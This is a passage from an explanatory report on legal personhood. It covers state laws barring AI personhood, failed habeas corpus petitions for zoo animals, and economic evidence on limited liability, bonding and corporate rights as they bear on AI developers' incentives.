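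Legal personhood has never required consciousness, as the example of companies shows. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* criticises legislators for using human genetics as the test, since that cannot explain why corporations are persons. Senator Michelle Stennett raised the same inconsistency in Idaho, and Nichols answered only that her bill would not affect companies. Exempting companies is hard to defend as a theory of personhood, but it makes sense if the aim was to protect existing businesses from new plaintiffs.

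These laws are ordinary statutes, so a later legislature can repeal them or make an exception by majority vote. The Regulatory Review therefore exaggerates when it also says that they close the question permanently. Utah's law restricts the legislature too, but that would not prevent either change, because one legislature generally cannot bind the next. The large majorities in Idaho, Utah and Tennessee make repeal unlikely soon, and the ban may last a long time for rivers and animals, whose supporters have less influence over state politics.

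Companies that want AI to run a business could more easily ask for changes in company law. Idaho's statute protects business entities that the state recognised before 1 July 2022, so a company run by software could use an existing form. A new form created for AI might lead to a dispute. Linda Halsey, a legal scholar whom Liebman cites, has argued that Idaho should repeal the AI part of its ban because that part conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI operates.

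## Court cases for animal personhood

American courts have so far rejected every petition to free an animal as a legal person. *Rights for Robots* (Gellers, 2021) notes a few victories in Argentina, Colombia and India. Animal cases are a closer comparison than river cases for the prediction that legal status would make developers treat AI systems better, because a ruling would bind whoever keeps the animal, usually its owner.

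### Why lawyers chose habeas corpus

Habeas corpus is a court procedure for challenging detention. A judge orders whoever is holding a prisoner to justify the detention, and the prisoner goes free if it is unlawful. The order, called a writ, applies to private captors as well as the state.

The Nonhuman Rights Project began seeking legal personhood for chimpanzees in 2013 and later sought it for elephants. The first two chimpanzees it represented were Tommy, who lived in a small cage on a used trailer lot in Gloversville, New York, and Kiko, who lived in a cage in a cement storefront in Niagara Falls (Fahey, 2026, *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*). The lawyers argued that chimpanzees are autonomous, meaning able to direct their own lives, and that confining them at all was unlawful. They did not allege cruelty or ask for better cages.

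Habeas corpus let campaigners challenge confinement that welfare laws often permit. When the group sued the Bronx Zoo over an elephant called Happy, it did not dispute that the zoo complied with every law on elephant care. Habeas corpus also lets one person act for another. Pennsylvania's statute allows an application "by or on behalf of any person". If an elephant counted as a person, this would solve Stone's problem of who sues. And because judges had developed the writ, they could extend it without waiting for a legislature. They had used it before to free enslaved people, whom the law classed as property.

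Habeas corpus suits animals badly in one respect. It normally ends in release, but the lawyers did not want the animals set loose, so they asked for transfers to sanctuaries. Several courts replied that the writ is not for moving a prisoner from one form of confinement to another. Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting in the case of Happy the elephant, answered that judges had once used it to take a child from her father's control and place her in someone else's custody.

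### How the cases ended

All the cases below began as habeas corpus petitions, although Sandra's lawyers won with a separate constitutional claim.

| Animal | Outcome | The animal afterwards | The keeper afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tommy and Kiko, chimpanzees, New York | Lost in 2014–15 and again in 2017–18 | Tommy went to a Michigan zoo and died there; no court moved Kiko | Owners under no order to change anything |
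| Happy, elephant, New York | Lost 5–2 in 2022 | Stayed at the Bronx Zoo after the ruling | Had already decided to end its elephant programme |
| Five elephants, Colorado | Lost 6–0 in January 2025 | No court-ordered move; one, Kimba, died in 2026 | Called the lawsuit frivolous |
| Seven chimpanzees, Michigan | Lost in October 2025; top court refused an appeal in July 2026 | No court-ordered move | Did not have to defend the confinement |
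| Five elephants, Pittsburgh | Lost in October 2026 | No court-ordered move | Under no order to change anything |
| Mari and Vaigai, elephants, Honolulu | Lost twice; top court heard the case in November 2026 | Still at the zoo at the time of the hearing | City opposes the petition |
| Sandra, orangutan, Argentina | Judge declared her a "non-human person" in 2015 | Moved to a Florida sanctuary in 2019 | City closed the zoo in 2016 and turned it into an ecopark |
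| Cecilia, chimpanzee, Argentina | Won in November 2016 | Moved to a Brazilian sanctuary in April 2017 | Province turned the zoo into an ecopark |
| Estrellita, woolly monkey, Ecuador | Constitutional Court found violations of her rights in 2022 | Had died in 2019 | Court ordered new rules on the treatment of wild animals |
| Chucho, spectacled bear, Colombia | Won in July 2017; another chamber reversed the ruling in August, and the Constitutional Court agreed in 2020 | Stayed at Barranquilla's zoo | No lasting duty |

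The American cases in the table concern 22 animals, and no court ordered a keeper to move any of them. Every decided case failed at adoption, the first of the four stages, because the judges refused to create the status. The cases show how reluctant American judges are to create it, but not how a zoo would behave if an elephant had a right to liberty.

The judges have mostly treated the question as simple. The ABA Journal's *Animal Law* reports that Colorado's Supreme Court thought it "boils down to whether an elephant is a person". Kunselman (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, called the five elephants "chattels", or movable property, and disposed of the appeal without oral argument. Hiraoka (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu*, gave more reasons for the decision of Hawaii's appeals court. He held that the ordinary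 meaning of "person" excludes animals and that the state's habeas corpus statute had replaced the version judges developed, so the lawyers could not rely on that version. In New York, by contrast, the majority accepted that judges decide how far habeas corpus extends and that the legislature cannot cut it back.

### Happy's case and the fear for farms and laboratories

Happy, an elephant, had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years when New York's highest court ruled on her case. The zoo kept her apart from its only other elephant because the two were hostile to each other. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, DiFiore (2022) wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects human beings "because they are humans", so Happy's intelligence made no difference.

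DiFiore also argued that legal persons often have duties as well as rights, and that corporations can carry out duties but elephants cannot. Wilson replied that this confuses who can grant rights with who can hold them. A baby has rights but no duties, as Kurki's account of personhood allows. DiFiore held that humans can accept duties as a species, even if some individuals cannot. But this makes species membership decisive, which was the point in dispute.

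Much of the majority's concern was about the consequences of ruling for Happy. DiFiore predicted "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society" that would threaten property rights, farming and medical research, and raise doubts about whether people could keep pets. She asked what would stop the right from spreading to cows, pigs and chickens, which farmers routinely confine more tightly than the zoo confined Happy. She also warned that courts would have no clear standard for deciding which species qualified or who could sue for them, and that owners would have to defend themselves against large numbers of petitions.

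The Bronx Zoo and its supporters warned that a ruling for Happy the elephant would lead to lawsuits over pets and farm animals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bronx Zoo elephant named Happy isn’t a person, court rules* (2022). The New York Farm Bureau and the National Association for Biomedical Research filed briefs in the case, according to the New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*. A precedent could have applied to farmers and laboratories too. Three veterinary bodies also opposed personhood for Happy, according to the AVMA's *New York state appeals court rejects legal personhood for elephant*. The Michigan judges raised the same concern in 2025, writing that an exception for intelligent animals "has no natural stopping point", as CBS News' *Chimpanzees don't have human rights, must stay in Michigan zoo, court rules* reports.

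Wilson began his dissent with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the same zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906. No statute forbade the exhibition, and Wilson argued that a lawful confinement can still be unjust. He wanted judges to weigh the confinement's value to the keeper and society against the value of release to the animal. In his view, Happy's lawyers needed only to show that an elephant's confinement *could* be bad enough to justify a hearing. Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, based the right to liberty on autonomy, and DiFiore complained that Rivera had not defined the term.

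Wilson's test partly addresses the fear about farming. A judge might free an elephant from display but refuse to free a pig, on the ground that society values food more than seeing elephants. But the test would not prevent the flood of petitions. A judge would have to hear a pig farmer's case before weighing those values, so the farmer would have to pay a lawyer even though he would probably win.

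The majority's forecast has been tested only weakly. Argentina remained a major beef producer after Cecilia's lawyers won in 2016, but that ruling came from a trial judge in one province and did not bind other Argentine courts. A decision by New York's highest court would bind the courts below it.

### Relief for one animal

Cecilia, the last chimpanzee at the zoo in Mendoza, reached a sanctuary in Brazil about five months after the ruling. By then many of the zoo's animals had died and the province was already converting it into an ecopark, so the province might eventually have sent her away without a court order. Two elephants from the same zoo, Pocha and Guillermina, didn't go to a Brazilian sanctuary until 2022. This suggests that the ruling got Cecilia out sooner, though elephants are much harder to move than a chimpanzee.

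In 2015, Judge Elena Liberatori ordered the city of Buenos Aires to give Sandra, an orangutan, suitable living conditions, but Sandra did not arrive in Florida until four years later. She is probably the orangutan that the sponsor of Idaho's nonpersonhood bill mentioned when introducing it.

Ecuador's Constitutional Court recognized the rights of a monkey named Estrellita only after she had died. A woman had kept her at home for 18 years when officials seized her and put her in a zoo, where she died within weeks. The owner, who didn't know this, asked a court to return her. More than two years later, the Constitutional Court found that the owner had violated Estrellita's rights by keeping her away from the wild, and that the officials had violated them by moving her without assessing her needs. The ruling could help other animals only if the ministry followed it, and the ministry had done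 little to carry out the court's orders for Los Cedros.

A keeper facing a lawsuit can give up an animal without making it any freer. Tommy's owner sent him, without a court order, from his cage in New York to the DeYoung Family Zoo in Michigan. The lawyers had wanted him moved to a sanctuary, and they later sued the zoo over its seven chimpanzees.

### Changes at the zoo

A zoo that loses one animal can buy another, so a transfer is weak evidence that the institution has changed. The two Argentine zoos did stop operating as traditional zoos, and they moved many other animals elsewhere. But years of criticism, and the deaths in Mendoza, had put pressure on both governments before the rulings. The cases probably added to that pressure, but they were not the only cause of the changes.

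After two of Happy's companions died, the Bronx Zoo announced that it would acquire no more elephants and would eventually end its elephant programme. By DiFiore's account, this announcement came before the 2018 lawsuit, so the policy can't be credited to the lawsuit.

After winning its case in Colorado, the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo accused the Nonhuman Rights Project of publicising sensational cases to attract donations. The accusation gave no sign that the zoo was about to reconsider keeping elephants, though a zoo that was reconsidering would have good reason not to say so just after a lawsuit. *The NhRP's Statement on the Passing of Kimba the Elephant* (Holt, 2026) reported that one of the five elephants died in October 2026, less than two years after the ruling. Elephants in these cases are often old and can die before the litigation ends.

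### Zoos, laboratories and farms in general

India came closest to changing a whole practice through a court ruling. In 2014, its Supreme Court banned jallikattu, a sport in which men try to hold on to a running bull, partly because it held that animals have a right to live with dignity. After huge protests against the ban in January 2017, the state of Tamil Nadu changed its law to allow the sport, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 2023.

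The lawsuit most likely to have affected laboratories also failed in court. In 2015, the Nonhuman Rights Project lost a case for Hercules and Leo, two chimpanzees in a study of movement at Stony Brook University in New York. A year later, the Louisiana laboratory that owned them agreed to send all of its roughly 220 chimpanzees to a sanctuary. The lawsuit had brought Hercules and Leo to public attention, but the laboratory had a stronger reason to give up its chimpanzees, because new federal rules were making it hard to use them in research.

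None of these rulings is known to have changed how farmers treat animals. The clearest response from farming was political, and it helped produce Idaho's ban. Lawsuits over a few elephants may therefore have made rights for other animals harder to obtain.

### What changed without personhood

Federal agencies restricted research on chimpanzees without recognizing them as legal persons. In December 2011, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that most medical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. In June 2013, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, decided to retire more than 300 chimpanzees and keep up to 50 in reserve. In 2015, another agency listed captive chimpanzees as endangered, so private laboratories also needed a permit for invasive research. That November, the NIH announced that it would retire the last 50 and stop supporting such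 research.

The lawsuits cannot explain the 2013 decision, because Tommy's lawyers filed their first petition six months after it. They might have contributed to the later decisions, but by then researchers had shown almost no interest in using the reserve animals, so ending the practice meant giving up little. Retirement was also slower than the announcements suggested. In 2019, the National Institutes of Health decided that 44 chimpanzees at a facility in New Mexico were too frail to move to a sanctuary, so they stayed confined there even though the experiments had ended.

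SeaWorld, the American theme-park company, stopped breeding orcas under pressure from customers and regulators. In 2012, a federal court dismissed a lawsuit by the campaign group PETA, which argued that the company was holding orcas in slavery. The documentary *Blackfish* came out the following year, and attendance fell. In October 2015, California's coastal regulator approved bigger orca tanks in San Diego on condition that breeding there stopped. SeaWorld ended breeding at all its parks in March 2016, saying that public attitudes to orcas had changed. It kept the orcas it already had, some of which could live for decades. PETA had wanted them freed, so a successful lawsuit would have helped them more than the campaign did. But the campaign did more than the lawsuit would have done for the orcas that SeaWorld would otherwise have bred.

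Farm-animal law reaches far more animals than personhood cases do. In 1999, the European Union adopted a ban on barren battery cages for egg-laying hens, to take effect in January 2012. At the deadline, the European Commission estimated that about 47 million hens, roughly one in seven, were still in the banned cages. By April 2013, only Greece and Italy were far enough behind for the Commission to take them to the EU's Court of Justice. The ban doesn't account for all the other hens, because some farms had kept theirs outside cages for years. But most farmers who had to replace their cages did so, knowing that the date was fixed and that inspectors could recognise a barren cage on sight.

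The improvement for each hen was small. The old minimum was 550 square centimetres of cage per bird, less than a sheet of A4 paper. The law still allows "enriched" cages, which have a perch and a nest and provide 750 square centimetres per bird, about a third more. Cecilia, by contrast, was moved to a sanctuary. A right to liberty would demand far more of a keeper than any of these welfare rules, which helps explain why judges refuse to grant it and why legislatures find welfare rules easier to pass. Welfare rules also specify what a keeper must do, whereas nobody in Happy's case could say which confinements would be unlawful under such a right.

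### Can a lost lawsuit still help?

Supporters of these lawsuits can reply that even a losing case is useful because it attracts reporters, gives the animal a name, and may persuade a judge whose opinion helps the next case. The evidence is best for the effect on judges. Fahey, then on New York's highest court, voted against hearing Tommy's and Kiko's appeal in 2018 but wrote separately to question the idea that only humans can have such rights. Two judges dissented in Happy's case in 2022. The Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear the chimpanzee case in one sentence in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), but Justice Elizabeth Welch thought the case raised new questions worth considering, according to Michigan Public's *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo* (2026). The Nonhuman Rights Project has asked the court to reconsider in its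 *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026).

There is less evidence of pressure on keepers. American courts usually dismiss these cases before any hearing on how the animal lives, so the keeper's legal costs stay fairly low and no judge examines the enclosure. The cases can still attract publicity without such a hearing. According to *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026), about 500 high-school students watched the court hear the case of the elephants Mari and Vaigai on 9 November 2026. The court had arranged for them to attend as part of an education programme. The students learned that the two elephants live on 1.5 acres, but such attention changes a zoo only if visitors, donors or the city act on it.

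Measuring the effect would require comparing zoos that the group sued with similar zoos that it did not, to see which later sent elephants to sanctuaries, enlarged enclosures or stopped buying animals. No published study appears to have done this. It would be difficult because the group has sued so few zoos that one zoo's decision could reverse the result, and the group may choose zoos that are already under criticism. Some zoos also give up elephants without such a lawsuit, and a study that left them out would overstate the effect of lawsuits. Detroit's zoo, for example, sent its last two elephants to a sanctuary in 2005 after its director concluded that a cold climate and a small enclosure were bad for them.

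The Honolulu case could provide better evidence. *Order Accepting Application for Writ of Certiorari* (Devens, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) granted review after two lower courts had ruled against the elephants. According to blooloop's *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court* (2026), a lawyer for the city told the judges that a ruling for the elephants would be "a sweeping pronouncement" that altered animal welfare law. The immediate request is only for a hearing at which the city would have to justify keeping the elephants where they are.

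## Limited liability and how much care companies take

Nearly all large businesses are legal persons, so economists have few without that status to compare them with. They have instead studied changes in how much of a company's losses the law makes its owners or managers bear. Some of these studies compare firms affected by a change with similar firms that were not, so they provide stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the river or animal cases.

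### How losses move from owners to victims

A company that is a legal person owns its property and owes its debts in its own name. Legal personhood alone does not protect the company's owners, because the law could let creditors pursue them once the company's money ran out. Limited liability prevents that, so losses beyond the company's assets fall on someone else.

Suppose investors put $20 million into a chemical company, and a leak does $100 million of damage. The investors lose their $20 million. The other $80 million falls on the neighbours, on taxpayers who fund the clean-up, and on lenders and suppliers who compete with them for whatever remains. A bank can protect itself in advance by charging more interest or lending less, but the neighbours can't, because they never made an agreement with the company.

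Kelli Norfleet, a lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026), said that in bankruptcies after oilfield pollution, there often isn't much money left by the time anyone considers environmental costs.

### Why a company skips a worthwhile precaution

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a company may take too little care when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a precaution costs $4 million and removes a 10% chance of a $100 million accident. The expected harm is $10 million, so an owner who had to pay for the accident in full would take the precaution. A company with assets of $20 million can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $2 million and the precaution costs twice what it saves the company.

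| Company's assets | Expected loss without the precaution | Does it pay $4 million for the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2 million | No |
| $40 million | $4 million | It makes no difference to the company |
| $50 million | $5 million | Yes |
| $100 million or more | $10 million | Yes |

A company can have enough at stake to take care even if it couldn't pay for the whole accident. In this example, it will take care once its assets exceed $40 million. The AI electricity trader described earlier would need a little over $200 million in assets before its $2 million safeguard was worth the cost.

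Companies with few assets may also take on activities whose expected harm exceeds their benefit. If no precaution existed, and the chemical company expected a profit of $5 million before accident costs, the $10 million of expected harm would outweigh the benefit. But the company would expect to pay for only $2 million of that harm, so it would go ahead.

How much care a company takes also depends on the legal test for liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the $4 million precaution cuts the risk from 10% to 3% instead of removing it. Under strict liability, the company is still liable if the harm occurs, so the precaution saves it 7% of its assets on average, and it needs assets of about $57 million for the precaution to be worthwhile. Under a negligence rule, taking the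 precaution frees it from liability entirely and saves it 10% of its assets on average, so $40 million is enough. A company with $50 million would therefore take the precaution under a negligence rule but not under strict liability. The negligence rule loses this advantage if a court cannot tell what reasonable care would have been, which is more likely with a new technology.

In Shavell's model, companies care only about what they might have to pay. Real managers also worry about customers, regulators and their own jobs, so the size of the effect has to be estimated from evidence about actual companies.

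### Parent companies and toxic waste

The best evidence comes from Superfund, an American law on contaminated land. Since 1980 it has let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) charge a site's owners and operators for cleaning it up, even after the site has closed. The average clean-up costs $43 million. If a subsidiary cannot pay, the agency may try to collect from its parent company.

Until 1998, the parent's liability depended on where the plant was. Federal appeals courts in some regions held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Courts in other regions held them liable only on the ordinary company-law grounds for disregarding the separation between a company and its owner, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court adopted a narrow rule for the whole country. A parent is liable on those ordinary grounds, or if it ran the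 polluting facility itself. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget are not enough.

The ruling strengthened parents' protection in the regions with broad rules, which had about half the plants, and changed much less elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared the two groups using difference-in-differences. They found that subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% in the regions with broad rules, relative to the others.

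The sample covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. The figure is for waste released into the ground, which Superfund mainly deals with. Akey and Appel compared plants with the same parent, and plants using the same chemicals, so a parent's general decline or a change in demand for one chemical cannot easily explain the result. The two groups followed similar trends before the ruling. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, though a local recession or a change in public attitudes would have affected them too.

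The details also fit Shavell's account. The increase came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, whose parents had the most to gain from the ruling. Plants became 15% to 17% less likely to improve their production processes in ways that prevent pollution. Their output and employment didn't measurably change, so the increase came from taking less care rather than producing more. Subsidiaries also became about one percentage point more likely, from an average of 4.3%, to have a credit score that signals a high risk of late payment, possibly because their parents were leaving less money in them.

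A company with plants in both kinds of region could have moved its most polluting work to the better-protected one, which would make the ruling look more harmful than it was. Akey and Appel tested for this by adding up each parent's emissions of each chemical across its plants, and the estimates stayed similar. A broader test, by parent and industry, gave smaller but still statistically significant increases.

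An effect of 5% to 9% is modest. Separate federal rules on waste at working sites still applied, and most subsidiaries could expect to pay for their own clean-ups. The increase was about 17% among subsidiaries of publicly traded companies. Companies report these emissions themselves, but that should not bias the comparison unless the ruling also changed how honestly they reported.

Simple correlations can be much larger. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that one extra layer of companies within a corporate group was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. But groups with dangerous processes have the most reason to add layers, so some of that difference probably existed before they added them.

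### Small companies for dangerous work

The Bestfoods study shows what happens inside existing subsidiaries. Under the liability-shield prediction, companies will also create new legal persons to hold their riskiest work.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for evidence that firms use small companies to avoid liability for hazards that take years to cause disease. A manufacturer whose workers handle a dangerous substance may face huge claims decades later. If a small separate company does the handling, it may have closed by then. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how quickly small corporations entered risky sectors. This fits the prediction, but a count of new companies cannot show that larger firms set them up, or handed work to them, to avoid paying damages.

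*Accidents Waiting to Happen* used differences in Superfund-like laws between American states and over time to study how strict liability affects pollution releases. After allowing for the possibility that pollution leads states to adopt strict liability, it found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they had less to lose, but their number had not necessarily grown. Liability reduced pollution overall, even though it only partly reached some firms.

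More recent evidence comes from sales of oil and gas wells, whose owners must pay to plug them when production ends. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that American wells change hands often, especially those that earn little, and that these are especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue. After a sale, wells produce about as much as similar wells, but their owners are less likely to plug them. The buyers might be able to run old wells at lower cost, which would be a good reason for a sale but would not explain why they leave more wells unplugged. Sellers can pass the duty to plug a well to an ordinary company with less to lose, without creating a new kind of legal person.

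### Bankers with their own money at stake

Liability can also reach people other than shareholders and parent companies. In nineteenth-century New England, bankers could lose personal wealth when their banks failed. States then passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors by separating it from his. The laws applied to new marriages, so two bankers in the same state could face different losses depending on when they had married.

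*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied banks from 1867 to 1880. Banks whose managers had married after such a law borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married later may have differed in other ways, such as being younger. But the effects were strongest among those whose liability had fallen the most, and age alone would not produce that pattern.

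Some American states instead imposed double liability on bank shareholders. A shareholder who owned $100 of stock in a failed bank could lose the $100 and then have to pay up to $100 more. *Extended Liability at Early American Banks* found that double liability went with more concentrated shareholdings, and that switching from limited to double liability changed how much banks in New York and Pennsylvania borrowed relative to their capital. The concentration makes sense, since shareholders with more to lose have reason to own enough of a bank to monitor it. These findings show that owners and bankers responded to the rule, but a change in ownership doesn't by itself make a bank safer.

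None of these legal changes gave a company legal personhood or took it away. The subsidiaries in the Bestfoods study were legal persons before and after 1998, and a New England bank's legal status did not change when its manager married. Banks with double liability and banks with limited liability were both legal persons. The studies therefore measure the effect of liability rules, and a legislature could combine personhood with almost any of those rules.

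Personhood still matters, because a company has to exist legally before the law can shield its owners from its debts. But how much care a company takes depends on whom else an injured person can sue. A law that made AI systems legal persons while leaving their developers liable would give developers little reason to take less care. If the AI's liability replaced the developers', the evidence from Superfund suggests that developers would take fewer precautions, especially where the AI had few assets.

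### What limited liability achieves

Akey and Appel note that limited liability often gets credit for economic growth and the development of capital markets. The usual argument is that it makes small investors willing to buy shares in many companies. Someone who puts $1,000 into each of twenty companies can lose at most $20,000. If she were fully liable for all twenty, she could lose her house over one disaster. She would have to follow each company closely, and perhaps also check how rich its other shareholders were, since they would share the bill. Most people would invest in very few companies, or none, so large projects that need money from thousands of strangers would be much harder to finance.

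This is a good argument for protecting small shareholders, but a weaker one for protecting parent companies. A parent usually owns most or all of its subsidiary, appoints the directors and can read the accounts, so it doesn't need limited liability to spare it the work of supervision. Courts are therefore more willing to hold parent companies liable than individual shareholders. The developer of an AI system would be more like a parent company than like the woman with twenty investments.

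Parents could reply that subsidiaries let them try ventures that would otherwise be too risky for an established company, and that some of those ventures are worth having. The Bestfoods study partly tests this. Stronger protection for parents should have encouraged more activity, but output and employment at their plants did not rise. The study followed plants that already existed, so it would have missed a new kind of business that a parent started only because it felt protected. Shareholders do seem to have gained. Shares in the most affected parents rose by roughly 1% relative to others around the Supreme Court hearing, although there was no such difference when the Court announced its decision.

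Reputation and regulation also restrain companies, regardless of how much they can afford to pay in damages. SeaWorld, for example, stopped breeding orcas after it had already won in court. Such pressures probably help explain why stronger protection from liability for parent companies raised emissions by only a few per cent. They work less well on subsidiaries the public has never heard of, or on harm that takes decades to discover.

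### Making owners pay, or pay in advance

One way to reduce the damage limited liability does while keeping it is for courts to disregard the separation between a company and its owner, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Judges do this in limited circumstances, such as when owners have used the company for fraud or failed to treat it as a separate business. Macey and Mitts, quoted by Akey and Appel, found that underfunding a company "rarely, if ever, provides an independent basis" for piercing the veil. A parent company that keeps its paperwork in order can therefore leave a subsidiary with far too little money to pay for the harm it might do.

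Statutes can make parent companies liable for their subsidiaries more often than judges would, and Missouri's AI bill might do so. Until 1998, some courts read the Superfund law that way. Making parent companies liable works best when they have money of their own and can control what their subsidiaries do.

Alternatively, the law could require a company to have enough money before it starts risky work. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage. Because accidents are rare, its expected damage is about $100,000. A requirement of $2 million in assets would exclude operators who could easily afford the $100,000 and might have been reasonably careful. In the table above, a requirement of $100 million would exclude the company with $50 million, which would have taken the precaution anyway.

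Compulsory insurance excludes fewer companies, because they need only enough money to pay the premium. Few judgment-proof companies would buy it voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. In Shavell's problem, full cover for the accident would cost $10 million at a fair price, and for the company with $20 million in assets, $8 million of that would cover such losses.

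*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that insurance requirements tend to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they cannot. If the insurer can check whether the company has taken the $4 million precaution, it can charge $10 million when the company has not and nothing when it has, so the company takes the precaution. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way, and the company saves $4 million by skipping the precaution. Even the company with $50 million, which would have been careful without insurance, now has no financial reason to be, because the insurer will pay for the accident. Insurers can confirm that a factory has installed a safety valve more easily than they can judge how well it trains the people who operate it.

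### Compulsory bonds for Texas oil wells

Texas tried something close to compulsory insurance in its oil and gas industry. Many producers were so small that a serious accident or a few wells that needed plugging could bankrupt them. Two-fifths earned less than about $86,000 a year, in 2010 dollars. In June 2001, the legislature passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond, which guarantees money for the state if the operator fails to meet its obligations. Each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003.

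Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the policy substantially improved environmental outcomes among small firms. Firms that left the industry after the change abandoned 65% fewer unplugged wells per site they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%, and blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig. To check the last figure, Boomhower compared Texas with Louisiana, which had a similar industry but no such change, and estimated that blowouts in Texas fell by 51% relative to Louisiana.

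The law reduced pollution partly by driving firms out of business. The table gives the share of firms of each size that left the industry in the year before the bond rule and in the year it took effect. Each year runs from March to February.

| Size of firm | Left in 2001–02 | Left in 2002–03 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
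| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set their prices according to a driller's finances and safety record, so the rule was hardest on firms that had been careless. Those with the worst environmental records left. The small drillers that stayed produced less, and larger firms took over most of the wells. The number of violations by large drillers barely changed, as Shavell's model predicts for companies that already had enough to lose.

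The evidence is firmer for abandoned wells than for blowouts. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so it is unclear whether small drillers were responsible for the improvement. Blowouts and violations also began to fall when the law passed, some months before any firm needed a bond under it. Firms may have been preparing for the insurers' scrutiny, but another change in 2001 could have contributed. Boomhower checked the state regulator's other new rules from that period and found them mostly procedural.

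Small producers objected to the cost. Supporters of a 2003 Texas bill to repeal parts of the law argued that many small producers could not get a bond at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization. They were probably right about the price, but a high price may reflect a high risk. If so, a firm that cannot afford the bond also cannot afford to pay for the harm it is likely to do.

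A bond also has to be large enough. On federal land, the minimum bond covering all of an operator's wells in one state is $500,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). That is $50,000 a well for an operator with ten wells, but only $1,000 a well for one with 500. Officials may ask for more if they expect unusually high clean-up costs or if the operator has a history of violations.

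Regulators can be unable to act when bonds are too small. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes research on American coal mines and onshore gas wells that used twenty years of bond and production data. Regulators declined to enforce clean-up laws against firms that enforcement might bankrupt, apparently because taxpayers would then have to pay for the abandoned sites. A sufficient bond posted before drilling starts removes that problem because the clean-up money no longer depends on whether the firm survives.

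## Corporate constitutional rights and the regulation of business

A rule such as the Texas bond requirement restrains companies only as long as courts uphold it. American companies can use their constitutional rights, most of which came from judges rather than legislators, to challenge regulations. AI developers have begun to do this against AI laws.

### How companies came to have rights

The earliest cases concerned property and access to the courts. In 1809, the Supreme Court let a bank sue in federal court based on its members' citizenship. In 1819, it stopped New Hampshire from rewriting Dartmouth College's charter, because the charter was a contract and the Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts.

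The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868, whose main purpose was to protect people freed from slavery, forbids states to deny any "person" the equal protection of the laws. Railroads soon claimed that they were persons. *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) is usually cited as the precedent, but according to Quartz, the Supreme Court's opinion did not decide the question. The court reporter, a former railroad executive, included a remark by the chief justice in his published notes, and within a few years the Court was treating the remark as law.

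A federal judge had given the reasoning in a similar case in 1882, writing that courts should look past a company's name to the individuals it represents. At the time, California let ordinary landowners, but not railroads, subtract a mortgage from the taxable value of their land. Suppose ten partners owned land worth $10 million with a $6 million mortgage. They would pay tax on $4 million. If they put the land into a railroad company, it would pay tax on the full $10 million. The same ten people would bear the extra cost, so letting the company challenge the tax protects them.

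That argument works for property because every shareholder loses when the company overpays. It is weaker for political speech, since a company that spends $1 million on a candidate uses money from shareholders who may oppose him. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court argued instead that the value of speech to its listeners does not depend on who is speaking. *Citizens United* (2010) used both arguments. According to Quartz, the Court described corporations as "associations of citizens" with the collective rights of their members. The dissenters objected that shareholders often don't know about a company's political spending, and the majority answered that shareholders could hold managers to account through the company's own procedures.

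A year later, *Sorrell v. IMS Health* extended free-speech protection to the trade in data. Drug companies were buying records of what each doctor prescribed to plan sales visits, and Vermont restricted this unless the doctor agreed. The Court struck down the law because it singled out marketers and their message, while researchers and others could still use the same records. Justice Stephen Breyer warned in dissent that judges could end up second-guessing ordinary economic regulation.

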